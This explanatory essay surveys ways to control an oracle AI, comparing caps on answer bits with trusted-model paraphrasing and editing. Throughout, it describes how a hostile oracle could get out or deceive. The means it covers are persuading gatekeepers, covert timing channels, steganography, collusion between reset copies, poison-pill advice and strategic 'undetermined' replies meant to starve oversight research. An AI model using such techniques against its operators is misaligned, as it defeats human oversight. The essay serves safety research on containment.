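# Limiting what an oracle AI may say, compared with having a trusted system rewrite its answers

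## What is an oracle AI, and why limit what it may say?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that can affect the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery and has no connection to the internet. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online discussion forum, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) develops the idea at length and criticises various methods of controlling such a system.

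A developer may one day build an AI that is more capable than the people running it, and still be unsure what goals it pursues. Letting it act freely would be risky, but switching it off would waste its abilities. If it only produces answers, as an oracle does, controlling those answers might be enough to control it. Since about 2010, writers have proposed two broad ways to do this. The older proposals restrict the length, format and number of the answers. Later work allows fuller answers, but only after a second AI that the operators trust has reworded, corrected or replaced them.

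Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argued that a safe oracle should be easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, which take a great deal of description. They could all agree that a safe oracle is an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong concluded that safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. The gap may well be smaller, since Armstrong later grants that designing goals which provably keep an oracle harmless is "not much simpler" than doing so for AI in general.

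Boxing an AI means isolating it so that it can reach the outside only through channels its operators chose. Armstrong's version includes a metal cage that blocks radio signals, no limbs or moving parts, and perhaps a concrete bunker. Armstrong prefers "dumb" precautions to clever ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break through a wall.

Every proposal about an oracle's answers assumes that the AI is securely contained, so that the output channel, the route by which answers reach people or other systems, is the only way out. If the AI can get out another way, rules about its answers don't protect anyone. Containment can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

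### Why answers alone can do harm

Even an oracle in a perfect box can talk to its operators, and it could persuade them to let it out. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists arguments that a captive AI might use. It could offer its liberator wealth and power, or say that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases. It could predict a disaster, wait for it to happen, and then say that it could have prevented it. Armstrong adds that the operators' good character is no defence, because the oracle could offer a world without poverty or war, and that a capable system could exploit rivalries within the organisation that guards it.

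Once the operators publish an answer or pass it on, it may also reach another AI, a later copy of the oracle, or a person willing to help the oracle. A report that looks routine to the operators could carry instructions for any of these. If another program processes the answer automatically, the text could be an attack on that program. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), who wrote guidelines for software that confines experimental AI, name information leakage, social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security) and cyberattacks by the confined AI as the threats to guard against.

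An oracle could do harm through bad advice even if it never escaped and had no accomplice. It might supply the design for a brilliant new technology with a flaw that nobody can detect, which Armstrong calls a "poison pill". It might give answers that are each true but together push human development in a direction nobody chose. Or it might become so important to the economy that no one dares to turn it off. Harmful advice is probably the hardest of these dangers to screen out, because it can be an ordinary sentence with nothing hidden in it.

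### The AI-box role-plays

Much of the early debate was about whether an AI could persuade people to release it, and it drew on a set of informal games. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, kept meeting people who were sure they could never be talked into releasing an AI. He offered to play the AI over text chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, would resolve in advance to keep the AI boxed, then talk to it for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people had offered stakes in the thousands of dollars, and won only the first of them. Armstrong therefore reports three releases in five attempts. The Alignment Forum entry adds 26 trials by another player, Justin Corwin, and reports that both men got out on many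 occasions but not all.

These results prove very little, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on a trained operator. The players were also not a representative sample. They had approached Yudkowsky, whose policy was to play only against people who argued for boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded.

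The rules that Yudkowsky wrote up after the second game also favour the AI in some respects. The gatekeeper has sole power over the release, must keep talking, and may not consult real friends. The person playing the AI decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's source code. One reader remarked that a real operator could sleep on the decision and ask colleagues. The remark appears in the discussion of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a later game that the AI player lost and the gatekeeper found uninteresting.

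Other rules handicap the AI. The player may not offer real money, and a gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous blueprint doesn't lose unless they also agree to release the AI. The AI player is also human. The release rate among five self-selected opponents is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a very capable system could do. The games do give reason to doubt that a person can always just say no. They provide almost no evidence about short answers, because they allow two hours of free conversation, which is about as much text communication as anyone would allow an oracle.

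### The confinement problem

A version of this difficulty had come up in computer security three decades earlier. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, such as one that works out tax returns, on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading any other files. It is harder to stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson named this the confinement problem.

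Lampson's examples start with obvious leaks, such as writing the data to a file the service's owner can read, and become steadily less obvious. For example, the owner has to receive a bill, so the service can encode data in the amount charged. Restricting the bill's form cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more effort.

File locks are another way for the service to leak information. If the operating system prevents programs from opening a file that is already in use, the service can hold a file open to signal one value and leave it closed to signal the other. The owner's program can read the value by checking whether an attempt to open the file fails. With two more files serving as clocks, the programs can exchange a stream of these signals. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the disk while a second program measures changes in the machine's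 speed. That signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson points out that suitable coding will transmit a message reliably as long as the disk use has any effect on the machine's speed.

Total isolation would stop all of this, but Lampson dismisses it as impractical. The alternative is masking, in which the customer, not the service, determines everything that goes into each channel. The customer or a trusted intermediary calculates the bill from published rules, and the service keeps only the right to refuse the job. Enforcing this on every channel can take a lot of resources. A customer who accepts some leakage can use fewer by capping how much information the remaining channels can carry. The two later approaches to oracles divide in much the same way. Limiting an oracle's answers caps capacity, while having a trusted system write the final text is a form of masking.

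Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the confinement problem to AI and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment that aimed only to delay harm while people benefit from the system. The problem doesn't fit AI exactly, because Lampson wanted to keep a secret in, whereas an oracle's operators want to keep unwanted influence from getting out. Lampson also set aside the possibility that the service does its job badly, partly because wrong outputs give the customer evidence for a complaint. An oracle's operators often lack such evidence, since they may be asking because they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

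### Bits, covert channels and steganography

Lampson's "tens of bits" can be calculated. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so n bits distinguish 2^n messages. A bill for any amount from $0.00 to $9,999.99 has a million possible values, slightly fewer than 2^20, so it can carry almost 20 bits. The length of a text is a poor guide to how many bits it conveys. If the operators write 1,024 essays themselves and let the oracle choose one for them to read, the choice conveys ten bits, however long the essays are.

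Counting the bits in an oracle's text is safe only if no information gets out another way. A covert channel is a route that carries information but was not meant to. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. An oracle restricted to one-word answers could also send information through the timing of its replies, waiting one second to send a 0 and two seconds to send a 1. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe such timing channels as transmitting information by when something happens rather than what happens.

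Steganography means hiding a message inside one that looks ordinary, so it works through the channel the operators approved. A shopping list of ten items can be written in 3,628,800 different orders, so the order alone can carry 21 bits to someone who has agreed on a code with the writer.

Machine learning has made the technique much stronger. Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* describes an algorithm that hides messages in realistic text, images or audio so that an outside observer provably cannot detect them. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, notes that this method requires the two sides to share a secret key beforehand and the receiver to have at least a partial model of how the sender writes. An oracle in a well-run box would have trouble meeting these requirements, though Schroeder de Witt cites other schemes that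 need less preparation. It seems unwise for operators to rely on careful reading to spot hidden messages.

### Two responses and a common measure

One response is to restrict the oracle to answers that carry very little information, in the extreme case only a yes or a no. The other is to let the oracle write at length and put a second system between it and the reader. The oracle here is an untrusted model, a capable AI that may be working against its operators. The second system is a trusted model, usually a weaker AI, that its operators are confident is not working against them. "Trusted" refers only to loyalty, not to skill. Lampson used the word similarly, for a program that the customer believes will not leak data or help another program leak it.

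The trusted model can intervene to different degrees. In paraphrasing, it restates the untrusted answer in its own words. In trusted editing, it corrects the untrusted answer and keeps what is good in it. Deferral replaces the untrusted answer with the trusted model's own.

A ten-bit limit and a paraphrased essay do not look comparable at first. They become so when one asks how many choices the untrusted model still makes in what finally gets out. Suppose that a laboratory asks which of eight compounds to test first:

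- If the oracle may give only a number from one to eight, it makes a single choice worth three bits.
- If it writes a full page, it makes that choice and also settles the order of the points, the wording, the emphasis and what to leave out.
- Paraphrasing takes away most of the choices of wording, while the recommended compound and the reasons for it remain the oracle's.
- After trusted editing, the oracle's influence survives wherever the trusted model saw no cause for a change.
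- After deferral nothing of its answer is left, although it may still affect whether deferral happens at all, if something in the answer sets it off.

Checking the answer reduces the number further. If the laboratory can verify which compound is best, it will catch a wrong recommendation, so the oracle's only remaining choices, called its degrees of freedom, are among correct answers.

Limiting an AI to a few possible answers does not guarantee that it can do little harm. Schroeder de Witt makes this point about AI agents that cooperate to leak confidential data. If both sides already understand which fact would do the most damage, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, the sender can use its allowance to reveal that fact, which may take only one bit. On this account, a cap on information limits harm only if the sender does not choose strategically, the two sides lack the shared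 knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or the cap is lower than the information in the most damaging fact. An oracle that gives advice can cause similar harm without a partner. If one of the eight compounds is dangerous to handle, three bits are enough to recommend it, so the laboratory has to consider how much harm the worst permitted answer would do, as well as how many answers it permits.

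## Which limits on the length, format and number of answers were proposed?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect isolation alone to make an oracle safe, so their 2012 paper also considers ways to limit what the oracle can write. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites that paper for the point that isolating a misaligned oracle gives little guarantee of safety. Proposals after the 2012 paper set tighter and more exact limits. Some of the proposed limits would hinder an oracle whatever its goals, but others work only if it has goals of a particular kind.

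### Short answers, and no long conversations

The simplest limit is on the format of the answer. *Thinking inside the box* considers an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The third option lets an honest oracle avoid guessing when a question has no clear answer, but it also raises the information in each reply from one bit to about 1.6 bits.

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argues that an oracle with only these three replies would need considerably longer to manipulate anyone through social engineering. By a rough calculation, sending a message of 100 characters would take 300 questions. Plain English text needs 27 symbols (26 letters and a space), and three replies in a row have exactly 27 combinations, so the oracle could spell one character with every three replies. Someone outside would have to know the code. About two thirds of the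 300 replies would also be wrong answers, and operators who checked a few of them would probably notice.

Many useful questions don't have a yes-or-no answer, so the operators may want to allow a little more. The cost rises quickly:

| Permitted answer | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 |
| A probability to two decimal places | 101 | 6.7 |
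| A probability to three decimal places | 1,001 | 10 |
| 100 characters of plain text | 27^100 | 475 |

Armstrong's example of a fuller answer is the first three significant figures of a probability. A fixed number of decimal places is safer, because 0.412 and 0.000412 both have three significant figures, so the number of leading zeros could also carry a message.

Armstrong notes that a richer answer format gives more room for a hidden message but may save follow-up questions. To learn a probability through yes-or-no questions, operators could ask "Is it above 50%?", then, if so, "Is it above 75%?", and so on, halving the range each time. After ten questions they would know the probability to about one part in a thousand and would have received ten bits, about as many as if the oracle had stated it directly to that precision. Yes-or-no questions are still somewhat safer in practice, because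 the operators can stop as soon as they know enough and can wipe the oracle's memory between questions.

*Thinking inside the box* also advises against long conversations with no set purpose. Each reply influences what the operators ask next, so over an hour or two an oracle could steer them towards subjects that suit it, find out what each of them cares about and win their trust. The AI-box games allowed such conversations. Operators who write all their questions before hearing any answers avoid most of that influence, but they cannot ask what an answer meant.

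None of these restrictions depends on the oracle's goals. If an oracle has no other way to affect the world outside its box, a hostile one is limited to the same three replies as a friendly one. But the restrictions mostly slow an oracle down. Even a "yes" can be bad advice, and Armstrong accepts that an oracle can still influence people through the content of its answers.

### Deadlines and resets

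The operators can also set a deadline for each answer. This limits how much computation the oracle can put into an answer, and so how elaborate a plan it can work out. A deadline can also stop the oracle from sending information through the timing of its answers, provided that the operators release every answer at the deadline, even if the oracle finishes early. If the oracle could choose which of the 3,600 seconds in an hour its answer appeared at, the timing could carry almost 12 bits, compared with at most one bit for a "yes" or "no".

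A reset returns the oracle to its state before the question, so it remembers neither the question nor its reply. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists resets as a guard against long-term social engineering, in which an oracle uses its answers to many questions to carry out a single manipulation. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks resets as more useful than running the oracle inside nested simulated worlds or restricting the information it receives. It ranks restricting information last because a very capable system could deduce a great deal from any question, and the operators could not know how much they had given away.

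That argument also weakens the case for resets, because an oracle with no memory still reads the next question. If the operators ask "Now that treatment A has failed, should we try B or C?", the oracle learns that they have probably consulted it before and what the result was. Resets also make follow-up questions awkward, because the operators have to supply the background again each time, and that background gives the oracle information.

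Copies of the same program might be able to send a long message in pieces without remembering each other. Suppose every copy wants the group to get a message out, and each can tell from its question where it comes in the series. Each can work out the same message independently, so the seventh copy can send the seventh piece without ever having communicated with the first six. In *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, Armstrong therefore requires both a perfect reset and an oracle that does not share a "timeless goal" with its copies, meaning a goal that spans all their runs. The second requirement is an assumption about motivation, which a yes-or-no limit doesn't need. Resets help most against an oracle that cares only about its present run, or one that cannot work out its place in the series.

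A reset does not erase the operators' memories either, so after a hundred good answers they may follow the next one with less thought.

A cap on the number of answers would leave less time for trust to build up and fewer answers across which an oracle could spread a message. The cap is harder to enforce across a society than inside one laboratory. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* points out that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist. If twenty laboratories each allowed their oracle ten answers, there would be two hundred answers in total.

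### Safe questions

Yampolskiy proposed restricting the questions as well as the answers. In the paper that introduced this idea, on the confinement problem for AI, he sorts ways of communicating with an AI into levels, from unrestricted conversation to no contact at all. He settles on an intermediate level based on "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI's help if they had enough time. A group of experts could review each question before anyone put it to the AI.

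Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and the scientist thinks they are about equally likely to work. The scientist asks the AI which to try first, and the AI replies with a single bit.

Suppose that exactly one of the two cures works. A scientist will have it after three years if they choose the right one first, and after six if they choose the wrong one. Choosing by coin toss therefore takes four and a half years on average. If an oracle is right with probability p, following its advice takes 6 − 3p years on average, which is faster than a coin toss whenever p is above one half. The scientist knows before asking that they will find the cure within six years even if the oracle is wrong, and that the wait can't be shorter than three.

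Because the odds are equal, the scientist would have picked at random without the AI's answer, so each cure already had a 50% chance of going first. A hostile AI that can only choose between them can therefore at most double the probability of any bad result, compared with a coin toss. This is reassuring if the bad result was very unlikely to begin with, but less so if one of the cures has a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed.

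Yampolskiy goes further and argues that the AI would speed up progress without changing the outcome. That seems too strong. If the AI gives the wrong answer, patients wait three more years for a cure, and many will die in that time. If both cures work, the scientist may never develop the second one, so the AI's one-bit answer would decide which treatment the world gets. The two might differ in side effects, cost, or what else people could do with the technology behind them.

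Another advantage of questions that people can answer for themselves is that people can check the replies. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests asking only questions that the operators could eventually solve, and then testing perhaps a thousand of the answers exhaustively. The operators should pick these answers at random after the oracle has given them, because it might answer differently if it could tell in advance that a question was a test.

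If an oracle answered all of 1,000 test questions correctly, that would be good evidence that it is wrong less than about 0.3% of the time. This may not be enough, because an oracle that gave a harmful answer once in every 10,000 questions would still pass the test nine times out of ten, and one harmful answer might be enough to achieve its goal. Random testing is good at catching an oracle that is often dishonest, but it is likely to miss one that is dishonest only when the question is important.

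The main objection to safe questions is that few worthwhile questions qualify. Most of the value of a very capable oracle would lie in answers that people cannot find, such as a treatment nobody has thought of. Even when people could answer a question themselves, the options seldom seem equally good. A scientist who is 80% sure of one cure would not otherwise choose at random, so following an AI that recommends the other would mean trusting its word over a real reason to choose the first.

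The reviewers would also struggle to certify a question as safe, since they would have to rule out dangers they don't know about. And the operators would always be tempted to relax the rules. After a long run of good one-bit answers, asking for a choice among four cures would seem like a small step, and asking for a sentence to explain the choice would seem like another.

The scheme is quite robust within its narrow range. It guards against harmful advice by letting the AI choose only among options that people might have taken anyway, and against hidden messages by leaving almost no room for them. It makes no assumption about the AI's goals. Yampolskiy expected the protocol to prevent leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it. Babcock and colleagues, who include Yampolskiy, later wrote that these restrictions ensure that even a superintelligent AI could not trick an operator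 into doing something dangerous. The cancer example doesn't support that claim, because an AI that deliberately recommends the worse cure has tricked the scientist, although the scheme limits what it can gain by doing so.

### Shuffled answers

Babcock and colleagues describe a version of the scheme that adds secure shuffling to rule out social engineering. The AI answers a small number of yes-or-no questions, and the system shuffles the answers before releasing them. They cover the shuffling in a single line, citing Yampolskiy. How much it achieves depends on whether each answer is still labelled with its question.

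The answers to ten yes-or-no questions, in their original order, can form 1,024 patterns, which is ten bits. If the system strips the labels and shuffles the answers, a reader learns only how many were "yes". That number has 11 possible values, so it conveys at most about 3.5 bits. Removing the labels and order also makes the answers useless for most purposes, since the scientist would see a "yes" without knowing which cure it was about. This method would suit only questions where only the total matters, such as how many of ten drug candidates are likely to fail.

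If the labels stay on, the operators can use every answer, but anyone who sees all the labels can put the answers back in order and recover all ten bits. The shuffle would still prevent the oracle from choosing the order in which people read its answers, and it would hinder an accomplice who could see the answers but not the labels. It might be better for a simple program to send each answer only to the person who needs it. Ten people would then receive one bit each, and nobody would see the whole pattern unless they shared their answers.

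Shuffling defends against messages spread over several answers, whatever the oracle's goals are, but it doesn't stop a single harmful reply. Babcock and colleagues also mention adding noise to an AI's output to destroy hidden messages. When answers are this short, noise makes some of them wrong. If a program reversed one yes-or-no answer in ten at random, it would remove nearly half of the information the channel could carry, but one answer in ten would be wrong.

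Babcock and colleagues define security for this purpose as preventing an AI from sending any message complex enough for a social engineering attack. They leave for later work the question of how much information the AI can send before such an attack becomes possible.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

With the low-bandwidth oracle, which Armstrong helped to develop in 2017, the operators have to estimate that unknown amount. They call it K, the length in bits of the shortest message that could harm them. They then write a list L of permitted answers, and the oracle may only choose an item from it. The list must be short enough that the choice conveys fewer than K bits, which means log2 |L| < K, where |L| is the number of items. A list of 32 items conveys five bits, so it suits operators who are confident that no message of five bits or fewer could hurt them.

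Suppose that an investor wants to know which of 32 stocks to buy. The investor writes the list and sets up the box so that only the choice of stock can leave it. The oracle chooses. The investor buys the stock, waits a week and ranks all 32 by how well they have done. The oracle then receives a reward that depends on the rank of its choice:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here o is the option the oracle chose and r(o) is its rank, with 1 for the best. With 32 stocks, the reward is (32 − r(o)) / 31. Choosing the best stock gives a reward of 1, the second best about 0.97, the tenth about 0.71, and the worst 0. The reward falls by about 0.03 with each place, and a random choice gives 0.5 on average.

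Rewarding rank rather than profit means the oracle gains nothing extra from extreme events, because it can do no better than first place. If the reward grew with profit, the oracle would gain most from whichever choice sent a stock up a hundredfold, however that happened. But the reward still doesn't depend on how the chosen stock comes first, so a choice that somehow ruined the other 31 companies would also earn a reward of 1. So would choosing the least bad stock in a crash, although the investor can allow for that by replacing one of the stocks with "keep the cash".

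*Confirmed Selective Oracle* describes a similar design. The operators ask which of 1,000 stocks will rise most in the coming year, and at the end of the year they enter the rank of the chosen stock. The oracle's only objective is to make that number as small as possible. This is the same incentive as the formula above on a different scale, and nobody has to define "truth" or "accuracy" for the oracle. Armstrong admits that the goal is very unsafe in itself, since an oracle that escaped could arrange for a low number. The design therefore bars the oracle from asking clarifying questions, allows very little observation of it and gives it no other way out of the box.

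The oracle also has to allow for the effects of its own answer, because the investor will act on it and it may leak. A stock that would have come first if nobody had heard the prediction might come tenth once people hear it. Armstrong thinks this is acceptable, because tenth out of 1,000 is still an excellent choice and would score 0.99 on the formula.

Ranking every option is practical for stocks, which have prices, but not for things that people have to judge. *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to this design and to the counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer. In it, Armstrong suggests comparing the oracle's choice with a single random alternative. Suppose that a funder is choosing among a million possible AI safety projects. The oracle names team A, and the funder picks team B at random. A year later, the funder rewards the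 oracle if A has done better than B.

Comparing team A with one randomly chosen rival gives the oracle the same incentive as ranking every team. If A ranks r-th out of |L| teams, then |L| − r of the other |L| − 1 teams are worse than A. The chance that a random rival is one of them is (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), which equals R(o), the reward under the full ranking. The funder therefore has to compare only two teams, even if there are a million. One drawback is that the oracle's reward now depends on the funder's opinion, so a team that is good at looking successful would do as well as one that is successful.

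Choosing from a list of a million answers conveys almost 20 bits, compared with 5 bits for a list of 32, and no funder could examine every entry for hidden dangers. Every entry needs examining because the oracle will pick whichever permitted answer serves it best. Armstrong says in *Confirmed Selective Oracle* that the AI will choose an answer that leads to its release and a takeover of the world if the list contains one.

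The weakest part of the design is probably K. Nobody has a way to measure it, and it depends on who receives the answer. If an accomplice could do harm with a single bit, as in Schroeder de Witt's diagnosis example, no list with two or more entries would satisfy the condition. Five bits may well be safe for an investor with no such accomplice, but the investor has to judge that from their own situation before the mathematics can help.

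### Why the reward must be episodic

Even a correct estimate of K protects the operators only against a single answer. If K is 40 bits, one choice among 32 stocks carries 5 bits, far too few to be dangerous, but eight such choices carry 40. The design uses episodic reward to guard against this. *Contest* defines an episodic oracle as one that runs for a single episode, receives its reward by the end of it, gets no further questions before then and is motivated only to do well in that episode.

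A worked example shows what the rule prevents. Suppose an honest oracle earns an average of 0.8 a week from its stock picks, and a 40-bit message would persuade someone to let it set its own reward, after which it would earn 1 every week. To send the message, the oracle has to spend eight weeks choosing stocks to encode it rather than for their prospects. During those weeks it would earn about 0.5 a week, the same as choosing at random, and lose 2.4 in total. It would then earn an extra 0.2 a week and recover the loss in 12 weeks. An oracle that added up its rewards over time and expected to run for more than 20 weeks would therefore do better by sending the message.

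With episodic reward, the oracle in the first week would lose about 0.3 by choosing the coded stock and would gain nothing from later weeks, so it does best by naming the stock it expects to come first.

The length of the episode matters too, because a one-year episode gives an answer a year to have consequences that raise the oracle's reward. A reply in the discussion of *Contest* describes a hypothetical case in which a hostile AI is about to emerge elsewhere and one of the permitted answers would lead people to stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle has a reason to recommend something else. A one-week episode leaves less time for this, but it is too short to judge a research team.

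Of the limits so far, episodic reward depends most on the oracle's goals. The operators can decide when to give the reward, but they cannot simply choose what the trained system will care about. Training favours systems that score well, and a system with long-term aims might score just as well as one that cared only about the current episode. Another participant in the same discussion objects to arguments from incentives for this reason, and would rather ask what kind of system the training will find. If training produces an oracle with long-term aims, the list still limits each answer to five bits, but only resets and a cap on the number of questions prevent the oracle from spreading a longer message over several answers.

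The operators can depend less on the oracle's goals by asking questions that break into small parts they can check one at a time. A chemist planning a synthesis in several steps could ask which of 32 catalysts to use for the first step, try it in the laboratory, and ask about the second step only if it worked. An oracle that wanted to spell out a message would then have to do so using only catalysts that work. The combination of a safe is much less suitable because nobody can test the first half without the second. Asking two separate oracles for one half each would not help if the two could collude.

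## How much influence can very short answers carry?

Operators seldom ask an oracle only one question, and the information in its answers adds up. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" conveys at most log2 3, or about 1.58, bits per reply. Twenty-one such replies can form 3^21 different sequences, about 10.5 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. They could therefore identify anyone on Earth to an accomplice who had the same numbered list of people as the oracle.

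These figures are upper limits because they assume that the oracle can give any answer to any question. Suppose that the operators can check all twenty answers afterwards and would stop using an oracle that got more than two wrong. To stay in use, the oracle must give the honest sequence, change one answer (20 × 2 = 40 ways) or change two (190 × 4 = 760 ways). That leaves 801 sequences, or at most 9.6 bits, which is less than a third of the limit without checking.

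Probabilities are harder to police. The last digit alone carries 3.3 of the 10 bits in a probability given to three decimal places. Unless the honest forecast is very close to 0 or 1, the oracle can make it end in any digit by changing it by no more than 0.005. The operators would need tens of thousands of forecasts to notice errors that small. Over twenty forecasts, the oracle could send 66 bits this way, about twice as many as in twenty three-way replies, and every forecast would still look accurate. Operators who don't need so much precision can have a simple program round each forecast to the nearest 10%.

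Critics of the yes-or-no oracle object that the format limits nothing in the long run. Any program is a string of ones and zeros, so a user could extract a dangerous one by asking whether the first bit is a 1, then the second, and so on. A program of 10 kilobytes would take about 80,000 questions, so this won't happen by accident, but a user's script asking one question a second could get all of it within a day. An oracle that tried to hide the same program in its answers to ordinary questions would get about half of them wrong. The yes-or-no format is therefore quite good at stopping an oracle from volunteering a program, but it can't stop a determined user from extracting one unless the operators also cap the number of questions.

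### When two safe answers are dangerous together

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a shortcut that might tempt the operators of a low-bandwidth oracle. The operators are confident that no five-bit message can hurt them, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the last five. Each oracle stays within the limit by choosing from 32 permitted answers, but the combined answer is one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 ten-bit messages, and the operators have checked only the five-bit halves.

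For example, a list of 32 cleaning products might include both bleach and ammonia. Either can be reasonable for cleaning a floor, but together they give off a toxic gas. Someone who approved each product separately would not have considered any of the 496 possible pairs. Four oracles, each choosing from 32 answers, could produce more than a million combinations.

The two oracles, like reset copies of one program, can collude without communicating if each can work out the same ten-bit message and supply its own half. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which each oracle would get its highest possible reward by escaping and at least one unrestricted message would let it escape.

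As with the chemist's catalysts, it helps to check each part before asking for the next. Armstrong and O'Rourke would have the operators run the first oracle, confirm that its five bits are half of the correct answer, reward it and shut it down before running the second. The first oracle's episode ends before the second half exists, so anything the whole message might achieve comes too late to increase that oracle's reward.

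This works best when only one half can pass the check. If four of the 32 possible answers would pass, the oracle still has two bits of free choice. After five such rounds, the oracles have chosen among 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, all of which would pass every check. The operators are then back to ten bits and are relying on the oracles not to care about anything beyond their own episodes.

### How small is a small leak?

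Computer security specialists have tried to quantify how much leakage is tolerable. The US Department of Defense first published its criteria for secure computer systems in August 1983 and adopted them as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993). A section of the criteria, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, suggests three leak rates. The last column of the table below shows how much plain text each rate could carry in a day, using a 27-symbol alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The table also includes an oracle for comparison.

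| Rate | Treatment in the guideline | Plain text per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster counts as high | 1.8 million characters |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 18,000 characters |
| 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to record the use of anything faster | 1,800 characters |
| One three-way answer an hour | (not covered) | 8 characters |

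The guideline's limits are a poor basis for calling an oracle that gives 24 short answers a day extremely safe, even though they would usually allow a channel more than 2,000 times as fast. The figure of 100 bits per second was chosen because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and 1 bit per second was accepted largely because slower channels were expensive to remove. The National Computer Security Center concedes that no specific policy justifies the lower limits, and says that the right limit depends on what the system protects.

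Its guide gives two examples. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each of about two million bits, and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. A spy could extract up to 18 images an hour through it, less than 0.2% of the collection, and would probably be caught if they continued for long. The guide describes this threat as negligible. The second system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a whole key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate accepted in the first example.

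A rate can also mislead when the harmful message is short. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that sends one bit per use, with each use taking twice as long as the last. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four and so on. After n uses it has sent n bits in 2^n − 1 units, so its average rate falls towards zero as n grows, and by the usual measure it has no capacity. It still delivers four bits without error in the first 15 units. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion", which also includes the length of the sensitive message and how faithfully it arrives.

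An oracle that answers ten yes-or-no questions before its operators switch it off for good is a similar case. Its long-run rate is zero, but it may have delivered ten bits. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak can. Operators who fear a single short message have a system of the first kind, so they should limit the total number of bits the oracle ever sends, not only the number it sends per day.

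### Harm in the plain meaning of an answer

The plain meaning of an answer can do harm because the operators act on it, whereas a hidden message needs a reader who can decode it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that even an oracle limited to three possible replies could steer research by repeatedly answering "undetermined".

Suppose a funder asks whether each of ten projects is likely to succeed. The oracle answers seven questions honestly and replies "undetermined" to the other three, all about projects that would make oracles easier to inspect. The funder sensibly puts the money elsewhere. This is harder to catch than a lie, because if another funder made one of those projects work, a "no" would be plainly wrong, but "undetermined" might have been honest at the time. The funder could mix in questions that the oracle ought to be able to answer and see how often it declines.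 Removing the "undetermined" option would also prevent this tactic, but an honest oracle would then have to guess whenever it didn't know.

A prediction can also bring about what it predicts. The 2013 discussion of stock-picking oracles allowed for a tip that spoils itself, so that the best stock ends up tenth. A tip can also make itself come true, if investors hear it and buy. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those whose answers don't depend on whether anyone hears them. Tomorrow's weather is one example. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that hearing the oracle's answer doesn't change which answer is best. In symbols, the condition is:

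arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′))

Both sides range over every answer o′ on the permitted list, which includes a blank answer, ∅. R(o′) is the reward for an answer, E is the expected value, and "arg max" means the answer with the highest expected reward. The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the answer that scores best when the oracle gives it.

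A stock tip may or may not satisfy this condition. Suppose that, without a tip, stock A would gain 5% in a week, B would gain 4% and C would gain 1%. A tip raises the price of the stock it names, and the oracle earns its full reward if that stock gains the most.

| What a tip adds | If the oracle names A | If it names B | If it names C | Tips that earn full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5.5%, first | 4.5%, second | 1.5%, third | A |
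| 2 points | 7%, first | 6%, first | 3%, third | A or B |
| 6 points | 11%, first | 10%, first | 7%, first | A, B or C |

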